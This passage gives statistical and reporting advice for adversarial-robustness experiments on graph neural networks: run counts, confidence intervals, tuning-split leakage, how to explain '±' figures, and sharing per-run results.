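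Very few runs also give a poor estimate of how much results vary. With three independent runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. With five runs it extends 1.2, with 10 runs 0.7 and with 15 runs 0.55. Going from three runs to five narrows the interval much more than going from 10 to 15.

When each run takes a lot of compute, tuning is the obvious place to cut back. Trying twenty randomly chosen combinations of settings, instead of the whole list, gives an 88% chance of including one from the best tenth. A paper can also tune on one split and reuse the settings on the others. With the 10/10/80 division, though, about 80% of the first split's validation nodes become test nodes in any other random split. This leak is probably small if there are only a few settings to choose, but a paper should mention it.

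Researchers should fix the number of runs before looking at the comparison, or choose it using a pilot whose runs they exclude from the final result. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

### What to report about variation

Every "±" needs an explanation of what varied, how many runs it covers and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The last point matters because the standard error of 15 independent runs is just over a quarter of their standard deviation. The NeurIPS checklist, which Ennadir and colleagues include in their paper, lists much the same details.

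Papers should also report the settings searched for each model, the data used for tuning, how initial weights were drawn and the rule for stopping training. A result for a targeted attack could then read: "The model misclassified 37% of targets, with a standard deviation of 4 points over 15 runs (5 splits × 3 seeds). Each run had 50 targets. For each split, we compared 48 combinations of settings on clean validation nodes."

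The most useful addition is a file with the result of every run, labelled by split, seed and attacked graph, along with the splits and target lists. Other researchers can then test a new defence under the same conditions and make a paired comparison without repeating the old experiments.
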